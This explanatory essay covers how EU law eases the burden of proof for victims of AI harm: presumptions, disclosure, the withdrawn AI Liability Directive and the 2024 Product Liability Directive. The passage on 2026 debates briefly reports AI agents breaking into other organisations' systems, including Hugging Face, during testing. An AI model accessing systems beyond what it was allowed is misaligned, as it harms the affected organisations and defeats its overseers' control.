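# Presumptions of causality and the burden of proof for victims of AI harm

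## Why is AI harm hard to prove, and what can the law do about it?

Civil liability law requires one person to compensate another for harm in certain circumstances. The injured person normally bears the burden of proof, which means they lose if they cannot prove their claim. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this burden heavier because much of what the claimant needs to know lies inside software that somebody else built and that often only its maker can inspect. Two remedies have dominated the European debate. The first is a rebuttable presumption, which requires a court to treat one fact as true once the claimant has shown certain other facts, unless the opponent disproves it. The second is disclosure of evidence, in which a court orders a party to hand over relevant evidence it holds.

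### What a claimant has to prove

European law offers roughly three routes to compensation, which the European Commission compared in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). In fault-based liability, the claimant must prove damage, that the defendant carelessly or intentionally breached a duty, and that the breach caused the damage. In product liability, the claimant need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Strict liability in its purest form requires neither fault nor defect. If a car injures someone, for example, it is usually enough that the injury resulted from a risk for which the owner is liable. All three routes require causation, which Infantino describes as a firm requirement of Western tort law in *Causation theories and causation rules*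 (2015).

The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how convinced the court must be. English and American judges generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, which lawyers read as a probability above 50%. In most of continental Europe, a civil court is usually assumed to need to be about as convinced as a criminal one, though some scholars think the gap between the two approaches is smaller in practice than the formal standards suggest. A claimant whose expert puts the chance that a software fault caused the injury at 60% might therefore win in Dublin but lose in Munich.

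### A robot, a stroller and a banner

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a specific accident. A fleet of autonomous robots cleans a pedestrian zone while an employee watches several of them from a control centre. Somebody parks a colourful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. A robot does not recognise the stroller as an obstacle and drives into it, damaging the stroller and slightly injuring the baby.

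The victim can easily prove the damage, but almost nothing else. The vision model may have merged the stroller with the banner. A recent update may have raised the confidence threshold for treating a detection as a real obstacle, so that the robot detected something but ignored it. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to fool the model, or an attacker may have jammed the sensors. The supplier of the vision system may have been slow to release a fix, or the cleaning company may have had the fix and never installed it. Perhaps the employee was not paying attention or had a bad interface to work with. Depending on the explanation, the right defendant could be the maker of the robot, the supplier of a component, the company running the fleet, or a vandal who is unlikely to be found.

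With an expert who has access to the logs, the claimant may find that the stroller is missing from the robot's list of detected objects, if the robot keeps one. The raw sensor data may also let her rule out jamming. She can then suppose that the robot drove on because it failed to detect the stroller, and that may be enough for a provisional case. But no one was holding the stroller, so it might have rolled into the robot's path. The defendant can also show the same robot behaving perfectly in a nearly identical scene with slightly different light.

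Fernández Llorca and colleagues trace the difficulty to several properties of machine learning. These models learn statistical associations from data, not causes, so there may be no step in the computation that an expert can identify as the reason for the collision. They are opaque even to their developers. Where the training data are thin, or the model has fitted them too closely, a tiny change in the input can flip the output, which makes a failure hard to reproduce. If the system keeps learning after its release, the claimant also has to show that the flaw was already there when it was released. The researchers give this last problem less weight than most writing on the subject, because safety regulators are unlikely to approve a street robot that changes its own behaviour.

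An AI system's autonomy makes fault harder to prove. When no human chose the action that caused the harm, the claimant must show that a particular person had earlier failed to take the required care. A long supply chain increases the number of people who might be at fault.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues invented this case and designed it to be hard. They left out self-driving cars because motor insurance would pay, left out victims who could rely on a contract, and assumed that the claimant pursues the AI suppliers. They made it easier in one respect by assuming that the defendant hands over documentation, data and logs. The Commission used the same stroller example in its own analysis, and conceded in 2022 that no court had yet decided a case in which the problem had arisen. Its evidence was opinion from its public consultation, in which 167 of 227 respondents agreed that victims could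 struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Perhaps more telling, 35 of the 85 businesses agreed and 24 disagreed, even though businesses are the likely defendants.

The Commission also thought that the problem disappears when a human acts on an AI system's advice, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis, because the claimant can then sue the human. But a doctor who reasonably relied on a bad recommendation may not have been careless, in which case the patient would again face the difficulty of proving a claim over the software.

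### Inference from circumstances

The mildest help a court can give is to accept the accident itself as evidence. Common-law courts call this res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself", and usually trace it to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863, English Reports). A barrel of flour fell from a window above a shop in Liverpool and injured a man walking past. No witness could explain why it fell, and the trial judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence of negligence. The Court of Exchequer reversed the decision. Chief Baron Pollock thought it "preposterous" that the injured man should have to call witnesses from the warehouse. He reasoned that the barrel was in the shopkeeper's custody and would not have rolled out of the warehouse without some negligence, so the shopkeeper had to prove any facts to the contrary.

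Pollock also agreed that many accidents do not justify an inference of negligence. Under the modern American rule, as Casebriefs' *Byrne v. Boadle* states it, the claimant must persuade a jury that, more likely than not, the event does not happen without negligence, but need not rule out every other cause.

Scholars still disagree about what res ipsa loquitur does. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) describes scholars who treat it as an inference, a presumption or a myth, and cites a 1929 article according to which some courts, "perhaps unguardedly", hold that it moves the burden of proof itself. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses if the doctrine only permits an inference, but wins if it moves the burden to the defendant. A judge in the Californian case *Raber v. Tumin*, published by Cetient, warned that "only confusion can result" from mixing the two. Even if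 the doctrine only permits an inference, the claimant's case survives where the judge would otherwise have dismissed it, and a defendant who offers no explanation runs a real risk of losing.

A heavy machine running into a parked stroller resembles a falling barrel, but the condition about negligence is harder to meet. Even a carefully built model makes mistakes, at a rate its developer may have measured and published. As an illustration, if one fleet operator in ten is negligent, and negligence makes this kind of collision five times as likely, then 5 out of every 14 collisions will involve a negligent operator. That is 36%, which falls short of more likely than not. Negligence would have to make a collision more than nine times as likely to meet that standard. The barrel was an easy case because careful warehouses hardly ever drop one, so a falling barrel probably meant negligence.

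Another judge in *Byrne*, Baron Bramwell, reasoned that the defendant knew how the accident had happened and chose not to tell the jury. But a company that rents an opaque model may not know how a harm happened. Many AI harms also involve no visible accident like the falling barrel in *Byrne*. For example, an applicant whom recruitment software wrongly rejects receives the same letter as one whom it rejects correctly.

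### Presumptions and reversals

Judges must apply a presumption, whereas they can choose whether to draw an inference. BGHZ 51, 91 (1968), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, is a good example of a presumption. In November 1963 a vet inoculated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. Within days the disease broke out, and more than 4,000 birds died. Laboratories found bacteria and live virus in bottles from the same batch of vaccine. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, so she had to prove that it was at fault, but nobody could say for certain how the bacteria had got into the vaccine.

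The judges gave her two ways around the gap. German medicines law prohibited the sale of harmful vaccines, and anyone who breaches a statute meant to protect others is presumed to be at fault unless they produce facts that disprove it. This presumption covers only fault.

In the Bundesgerichtshof's judgment BGHZ 116, 104 (1991), about a wedding party and a salmonella-infected pudding, the same court narrowed this rule. Breach now suggests fault only where the statute prescribes conduct in such detail that a breach points to carelessness. A statute that merely forbids a harmful result is not enough. (It is hard to see how the medicines provision of 1968, at least as that judgment describes it, would pass the test.)

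This refinement matters for AI because the EU's AI Act contains fairly detailed safety and documentation requirements for high-risk AI systems, its most strictly regulated category. The Act provides no compensation for victims, but if a court accepted these requirements as protective rules of this kind, a proven breach could stand in for proof of carelessness. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which was never adopted, would have used such breaches to make causation easier to prove. But a claimant has to prove the breach first, and although the AI Act requires providers to keep records and logs, it gives victims no right to see them.

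The fowl-pest case is best known for the court's other holding, that even without a statute, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone in ordinary use must show that it was not to blame. This reverses the burden of proof on fault. The farmer still had to prove, as she would have anyway, that the vaccine was defective when delivered and that it killed her chickens. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer organises the production and can explain it, while the size and technical complexity of the business make it practically impossible for an outsider to find the cause. They refused to impose strict liability, which they considered a matter for the legislator.

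Clearing oneself was difficult. The manufacturer's own expert considered that its manual bottling met normal requirements, but he had also suggested several improvements. The judges found these neither technically nor financially excessive and held that the company had not exonerated itself. In 1991 the court extended the reversal of the burden of proof to small family businesses, though not to the employees who do the cooking. It also held that a restaurant owner who buys from a reliable source needs to test the ingredients only when there is a specific reason to.

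The reasoning of 1968 applies almost unchanged to AI developers, but it would help claimants only in part. In the stroller case, the reversal would mean that the parents no longer had to prove that the robot's maker was careless. They would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect, not a missing brake, caused the collision. A developer that tested thoroughly and bought its data from reputable suppliers might also be able to show that it was not careless, and the baby's family would then bear the loss from the error that remained.

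Italy's Civil Code reverses the burden of proof for dangerous activities (text reproduced in Sport e Impianti's *Estratti codice civile e penale*, 2024). Under the ordinary rule in Article 2043, anyone who intentionally or carelessly causes unjust harm must pay. Under Article 2050, anyone who causes harm in the course of an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used must pay unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it. According to Salanitro's *I criteri di imputazione della responsabilità civile* (2025), most Italian decisions treat this as presumed fault and a minority as strict liability. The defendant must show that the precautions required by technical practice or ordinary diligence could not have prevented the harm; showing that it was unforeseeable is not enough.

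Bonamini, in *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, considers Article 2050 a possible basis for liability for AI harm. Its phrase "the means used" could plausibly cover a delivery drone, but is much less likely to cover recruitment software. The claimant must also prove that the activity caused the harm, and Salanitro cites a line of Italian judgments under which the claim fails if the cause remains unknown or uncertain. That may be tolerable in the stroller case, because the robot visibly hit the stroller and the claimant need not identify the faulty component. Nor can claimants simply combine the best parts of each regime. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Italy's Court of Cassation sent back an award over a flu vaccine, after the manufacturer complained that the lower court had combined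 product liability, Article 2043 and Article 2050.

### Strict liability

Strict liability does not depend on fault. Article 2051 of the same code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody unless they prove a fortuitous event. In 2022 the Court of Cassation, sitting in its most authoritative formation, confirmed that this liability is strict. The claimant must prove that the thing caused the damage, and the custodian's diligence is irrelevant. The custodian can avoid liability only by proving an unforeseeable and unavoidable event, whether natural or the act of the victim or a third party. Salanitro is sceptical that courts keep to this, because in many decisions they accept as fortuitous anything that ordinary diligence could not have foreseen or avoided, which makes fault relevant again to the defence.

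Strict liability for operators suits the stroller case best of all these tools. The cleaning company has custody of the robot and the robot hit the stroller, and both facts can be proved without examining the vision model. Strict liability fits less well when the harm comes from a decision, such as a refused job, rather than a physical object. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that an operator who pays will probably try to recover the money from its suppliers, so the companies will then have to argue about fault or defect. They are better equipped to do so than the victim because they have contracts and engineers. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. Product liability, which the 2024 Product Liability Directive extends to software, is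 strict in a weaker sense, because the claimant still has to prove a defect.

### When any of several parties could be to blame

All of these tools work only if the claimant knows whom to sue. American courts have gone furthest in helping claimants who do not. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two hunters fired at the same quail, and birdshot hit their companion in the eye and face. Both shooters had been negligent, but he could not prove whose shot had hit him. The court shifted the burden of proof on causation to them, so each had to show that he was not responsible. According to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, the burden shifts if the defendants were negligent and the claimant can show that no third person could have caused the injury.

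The stroller accident could involve three parties: a developer that supplied the vision model, a robot maker that adapted it and raised the confidence threshold, and a cleaning company, the deployer, that skipped an update. To rely on *Summers*, the claimant would first have to prove that all three were negligent, which the system's opacity prevents. The second condition fails if a vandal's stickers might have caused the accident. The hunters' faults were also alternatives, since the shot came from one gun or the other, whereas faults in a software supply chain often combine. If the accident required both the altered threshold and the skipped update, each was a cause under ordinary principles, and the claimant can sue the robot maker and the cleaning company without *Summers*.

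Courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine. A California Court of Appeal (1964) refused to apply it to a child's injury from a gate that several vehicles had allegedly struck. The little testimony about other impacts did not give the date, force or effect of any of them. A claimant with incomplete logs would be in much the same position.

Market-share liability relaxes the condition about third persons. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California dealt with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that injured their daughters many years later. Around 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The rule in *Summers* did not help, because the company that made the pills might not have been among the defendants. The court allowed a claimant who sued the makers of a substantial share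 of the market to recover from each company in proportion to its share, unless that company proved that it could not have made the pills.

Market-share liability works for DES because the pills were interchangeable and each maker's share of sales approximated its share of the harm. An AI developer, adapter and deployer contribute different things to a single system, so there is no market share by which to divide the blame. The closest AI parallel to DES is probably an openly downloadable model that many companies host in identical copies, where the victim can identify the model but not the host. Even then, the analogy holds only if the hosts have not changed the model, since a host that adds its own filters or further training no longer supplies the same product.

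## What would the AI Liability Directive have changed, and why was it withdrawn?

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive, an EU law that member states must write into their national law. It would have introduced court-ordered disclosure and a rebuttable presumption in fault-based claims over AI harm in every EU country. The directive needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, but neither held a final vote on it. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, and members of the Parliament (MEPs) were still arguing about reviving it in autumn 2026.

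### From strict liability to presumptions

Earlier proposals went further. In November 2019, an expert group that the Commission had set up in 2018 recommended that AI products log their own operation where appropriate. A company that failed to keep the logs, or to give victims reasonable access to them, would have to disprove whatever the logs might have shown. In October 2020, the Parliament passed a resolution by Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP. The resolution called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file. The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* gives medical care and self-driving cars as examples.

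The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) was more cautious. The Commission had compared three options: easing the burden of proof, easing it and adding strict liability with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, or easing it now and reconsidering strict liability later. It chose the last, with a review five years after the directive took effect in national law. It called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool" and noted that national courts already used them. It thought a full reversal of the burden of proof would expose companies to more liability and might hold back innovation. It also thought it was too early for strict liability, because the AI products most likely to endanger the general public were not yet widely on sale.

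The choice avoided two measures opposed by most businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation. They considered strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the burden of proof completely, though smaller firms were fairly open to easing it. Consumer organisations, citizens and academics strongly supported both an easier burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance.

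The Commission argued that the directive would help businesses as well as victims. The legal basis was the EU's single market, and the Commission said companies selling AI across borders would otherwise face 27 diverging sets of liability rules. It estimated that its plan would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. But the proposal let each country keep any rules that were more favourable to claimants, so much of the divergence would have remained.

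### Article 3: disclosure

Article 3 would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The order could have applied to the system's provider, a company that had taken on the provider's duties under the AI Act, or the deployer (called the "user" in the 2022 text). Article 3 excluded other AI systems because the AI Act does not require comparable records for them.

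The proposed directive would have let a person ask a court to order disclosure before suing anyone, which matters when a victim does not know which company in the supply chain to sue. Under Article 3(1), the person would first have had to ask the company and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. Once a lawsuit was under way, Article 3(2) would have let the court order evidence from a company outside the case only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Article 3(3) would also have let courts order that evidence be preserved.

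Article 3(4) limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, for example the part of a data set that might prove a particular breach. The court had to weigh trade secrets but could still order disclosure, and it could restrict who saw the documents or attended the hearing.

Under Article 3(5), if a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this. Refusing a victim's private request for evidence would not have triggered the presumption. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains written comments from 14 governments, including Austria, which pointed out another gap. The presumption seemed not to apply to a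 company that defied an order made before the lawsuit began, even if the victim then sued that company.

### Article 4: the presumption of causality

A claim that a company's carelessness caused harm through an AI system depends on two causal links. The company's fault must have influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one, and that output or failure must have caused the damage. Article 4 would have presumed only the first link, and only if the claimant met all three conditions in Article 4(1).

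Condition (a) required the claimant to prove fault, meaning that the defendant had breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred", unless the court had already presumed a breach under Article 3(5). This requirement resembles the German rule on protective statutes. A provider's failure to file paperwork with a regulator would not have met the condition in a claim for physical injury.

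Condition (b) required that the fault was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, to have influenced the output. The Commission gave the example of breaching a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area of operation, where the damage happened outside that area.

The claimant would therefore have had to show that the causal link was reasonably likely before a court could presume it. This would have helped her only to the extent that her country's standard of proof, which the proposal did not change, was higher than "reasonably likely". The presumption would have helped claimants much more in Germany, where the standard is higher, than in Ireland.

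Condition (c) required the claimant to prove, without any help, that the output had caused the damage. The Netherlands expected this to be extremely difficult, citing the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering broke. The claimant would have to rule out the steering before the presumption could apply. The parents in the stroller case would have faced the same problem.

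Further paragraphs adjusted these conditions to the type of system and defendant. Against the provider of a high-risk system, Article 4(2) accepted only five kinds of fault, all breaches of the AI Act:

- training, validation or testing data below the Act's quality criteria
- a design that was not transparent enough
- a design that did not allow effective human oversight
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity
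- failure to correct, withdraw or recall a faulty system immediately

For claims against a deployer, Article 4(3) listed failing to follow the instructions for use, failing to monitor the system or suspend it where appropriate, and feeding it irrelevant data. Belgium pointed out that the duty to monitor would be of little use to claimants, because monitoring normally starts after the system has produced an output, and a deployer could easily show that the output would have been the same with proper monitoring.

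Under Article 4(4), the presumption would not have applied to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The Commission saw this exception as an incentive for companies to disclose evidence. Austria asked whether a company could escape the presumption by handing over its records. The text leaves this unclear, but a claimant who could not afford an expert to read the records could argue that she still lacked reasonable access to expertise.

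For all other AI systems, Article 4(5) applied the presumption only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. Article 4(6) exempted people using AI privately from the presumption unless they had materially interfered with how the system operated or neglected to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. Under Article 4(7), any defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

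### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a developer trains recruitment software on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The software then rejects a well-qualified woman, and no human looks at her application. Recruitment software is in a high-risk category, so Article 3 would have applied.

The applicant has only a rejection letter. Under the directive, she would ask the developer and the employer for evidence, and go to court if they refused. Her CV and the letter would probably not be enough to make her claim plausible, but figures suggesting that the software rejects women more often might be. The court could then order the developer to disclose its records of how it selected its training data and checked them for bias, perhaps on condition that only her lawyer and an expert saw them.

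To succeed against the developer, she would have to prove that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria. The court would presume this breach if she had already sued when the developer defied the order. Data that favoured men are reasonably likely to have lowered a woman's score, so she would probably meet condition (b). The court would then presume that the bad data led to her rejection. The developer could rebut this by retraining the software on balanced data and showing that it still rejected her. Leaving this test to the developer is sensible, since she could not run it herself.

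She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her damage. If 200 people had applied for one job, she might have been unable to show that she would have got it. National law, which the proposal did not change on this point, would have determined whether she could claim for a lost chance or for the discrimination itself.

Suppose a recruiter glances at her score and signs the rejection. Recital 15, in the preamble, excluded damage resulting from a human assessment when the AI system only gave information or advice, because the Commission saw no special difficulty in proving such claims. Belgium objected that humans review many important decisions, and cited the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's warning that companies could avoid the rules by having people rubber-stamp the output. I think this is the most damaging objection for cases like hers, because the AI Act requires high-risk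 systems to allow human oversight.

An employer that followed the Act would have tended to place itself outside the proposal.

Czechia objected that EU discrimination law already eases the burden of proof. In employment cases, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The applicant might therefore have done better against the employer without the proposal. The proposal would mainly have added access to evidence and a more realistic claim against the developer.

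### Objections from governments and industry

The Council and the Parliament put the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated an updated version, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which matched its terms to the final Act and changed little else.

By then many governments had lost interest. France recalled that at a meeting in May 2024 most member states, including France, had expressed serious reservations about continuing. In October it again asked that negotiations not resume. It argued that French judges could already order the disclosure of evidence and presume causation. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit. Sweden wanted the presumptions removed because they conflicted with its judges' freedom to weigh evidence.

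Other governments in the Council of the European Union's collection complained that victims would get too little. The Netherlands supported presumptions in general, but thought these conditions would increase the burden of proof for Dutch claimants and give defendants many points to litigate. Belgium found the system too complicated for the benefit it offered. Latvia suggested considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. Croatia accepted the presumption as drafted, and Austria, Italy and Lithuania could accept one in some form. The most common complaint about Article 4 was its complexity, but Sweden would have objected even more to a simpler text that was generous enough to satisfy the Netherlands.

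Hungary, which was chairing the Council's meetings, proposed a much shorter Article 4 in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October. The new version removed the references to a duty of care and to reasonable likelihood, the lists of AI Act breaches, and the separate rules for high-risk and other systems. Claimants would still have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage, which the Dutch considered the hardest part.

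The tech industry's main argument, which its representatives made to Euronews (2025), was that the revised product liability rules already dealt with liability. Industry and consumer organisations remained divided over whether more rules were needed. The industry argument is reasonable for a robot that injures a child but weak for the rejected applicant, because product liability compensates only certain kinds of damage, which do not normally include losing a job opportunity.

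Some MEPs agreed with industry. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quoted one Liberal who called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary" and said that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. The Parliament's Internal Market Committee later called it premature and asked for it to be rejected. According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, the committee's draft opinion criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios. That was a fair description of the evidence, since the Commission had no decided cases to cite, but cases would also be scarce if victims could not find out enough to sue.

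### Withdrawal and calls for revival

In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, explaining that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission added that it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. In the same programme, the Commission promised simpler rules and less paperwork for business.

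The stated reason was plausible but untested. The Council was badly split, but Poland, its new chair, had expressed interest in continuing. In the Parliament, Voss, who was in charge of the file, had only just begun consulting industry, and a plenary vote was planned for February 2026. He predicted that the withdrawal would lead to a "Wild West" that would benefit only big technology companies.

Euronews (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, gave MEPs further reasons in April. She preferred regulations, which apply the same text in every country, because member states apply directives differently. She also wanted the AI Act fully in force before proposing new rules. Her point about directives supports replacing the proposal with a regulation at least as well as it supports dropping it. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy*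 (2025), from the think tank CEPS, had already argued for such a replacement. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, instead asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its next package of digital reforms, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in a notice in the EU's Official Journal dated 6 October 2025. The Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but on 3 December its Legal Affairs Committee decided by an overwhelming majority not to. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed the result to solid opposition from the centre-right, and to progressive MEPs who did not want to weaken their case in another lawsuit. He expected the vote to end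 the proposal for good.

The subject came up again in 2026 after AI agents got into other organisations' systems during testing. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Dublin summit in October, Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

The dispute reached the full Parliament on 22 October. Socialists and Greens called for liability rules, and Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance by the Council", and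 that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules covered certain aspects of liability. In an interview cited in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Benifei argued that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating anyone.

Reviving the 2022 text would do little to address the incidents that prompted these calls. The proposal protected businesses as well as individuals, so a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into could have brought a claim. But a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, so the company usually could not have used Article 3 to obtain evidence. It would also have had to convince the court under Article 4(5) that proof was excessively difficult. France had noted in 2024 that the proposal did not account for the AI Act's newer duties for the most powerful general-purpose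 models.

Chatbots raise a similar difficulty. On 10 November 2026 Renew Europe, the Liberal group in the Parliament, held a seminar with Megan Garcia, an American whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The group's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) cited the Commission's promise to assess whether a new proposal was needed, and suggested that the assessment consider how easily families can obtain redress. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, said that a parent may see what a chatbot said to a child, but will find it much harder to learn how the company designed it to respond. Companion chatbots generally fall outside the high-risk categories, so parents could not have used Article 3 to obtain that information either.

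## What must a claimant prove under the 2024 Product Liability Directive?

While the AI Liability Directive stalled, the EU adopted the 2024 Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), which uses the same two remedies and replaces a directive from 1985. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. If her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and in several situations it must presume the defect, the causal link, or both.

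### Who can claim, and against whom

Suppose that in June 2027 a delivery robot drives into a woman waiting to cross the road. She falls, breaking her wrist and smashing her phone and a laptop she uses only for work. A company outside the EU built the robot and bought its vision model from a software supplier. A Dutch importer sold the robot in early 2027 to the delivery company that runs it.

She can claim for the wrist, including medical bills and lost earnings, and for any medically recognised psychological injury. Whether she also gets money for pain depends on national law. She can claim for the phone even if it was cheap, because the new rules drop a €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). She gets nothing for the laptop, because Article 6 excludes property used only for work. Lost personal files count as damage, though she has no financial loss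 if she can restore them from a backup for free.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. The recitals, the explanations printed before the articles in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), state that discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. The rejected job applicant therefore has no claim under this directive, and neither does a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into.

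Software is a product under Article 4, whether customers run it on a device, use it through the cloud or subscribe to it. Recital 13 treats a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. If the robot maker had built an exempt open-source model into its robot, it would be liable for the model's defects instead of the volunteers who wrote the model.

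The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot company might argue that a harmful answer is information and not a fault in its software. The directive does not settle whether this is right for text that a program generates, but it is not obviously right, because the recital's examples are all files with fixed content.

The woman can sue the robot maker, the supplier of the vision model if the model was defective, and the importer, who is liable because the maker is outside the EU. If she could not identify any of these companies in the EU, she could ask a distributor for a name, and the distributor would become liable if it failed to give one within a month. The delivery company is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the robot without the maker's consent and then put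 it back into service. Otherwise she can sue it only under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

### Disclosure under Article 9

Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The directive does not define "plausible", but it must mean less than proof, or disclosure would come too late to be useful. The woman might file a medical report, photographs of the scene, and a statement from a witness who saw that the robot did not brake.

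She could then ask for the recordings from the minute before the collision, the list of objects the robot detected, its software version, and the maker's test results for pedestrians in similar light. Under recital 42, disclosure includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds, so the maker cannot refuse merely because no such document exists yet.

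A claimant may receive a mass of data she cannot read. Article 9(6) therefore lets a court order the defendant to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. For the robot, this might mean a video with a box around each object it detected, instead of raw sensor files.

As in the AI Liability Directive, disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets do not automatically block it. The court would probably refuse a request for all the training data, but might allow one for the images of people at dusk. The court can protect trade secrets by, for example, giving the claimant redacted copies. The maker can also request evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. For example, it might request phone records that show whether she was on a call at the time.

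Article 9 has two important gaps. Only someone already claiming compensation in court can use it, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have allowed requests before a lawsuit. Any national rules on earlier disclosure still apply. Article 9 also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The importer may be able to pay her but have little more than invoices, so she may have to sue the maker abroad to get the design records. The delivery company, which is not a defendant, may have the recordings, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

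### Proving that the robot was defective

Under Article 10(1), the claimant starts with the burden of proof on every element, and national law sets the standard of proof. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

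It is less clear how this test applies to ordinary errors. Suppose these robots hit one pedestrian per million kilometres and bicycle couriers hit two. The maker could argue that its robot is as safe as anyone can expect, even though the vision model failed this time. The woman could reply that people expect a slow robot not to drive into someone standing still. She probably has the better argument here, but the maker's would be stronger if the robot had hit a child who ran out from behind a van.

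To prove the defect directly, the claimant would need an expert to show from the records that, say, the model often misses people in dark coats. If the maker fixed the problem afterwards, the update alone would not prove that the earlier version was defective. A recall would count as evidence but would not create a presumption.

Article 10(2) gives her three ways to avoid this work, each of which obliges the court to presume that the product was defective.

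The first applies if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9(1) requires. She would have to show the court what she requested and what is missing. The maker could then try to prove that the robot was safe, but it would be hard to do so with recordings it had refused to hand over. This route fails if the recordings no longer exist, because the maker can disclose only what it has. Unlike the AI Liability Directive, this directive does not provide for orders to preserve evidence, so she should write to the companies quickly and use any preservation measures national law offers.

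The claimant can instead show that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law that was intended to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. She would file test results or a regulator's findings, and the maker would file its own certificates and tests. Breaches of the AI Act could fall under this rule once the relevant duties apply.

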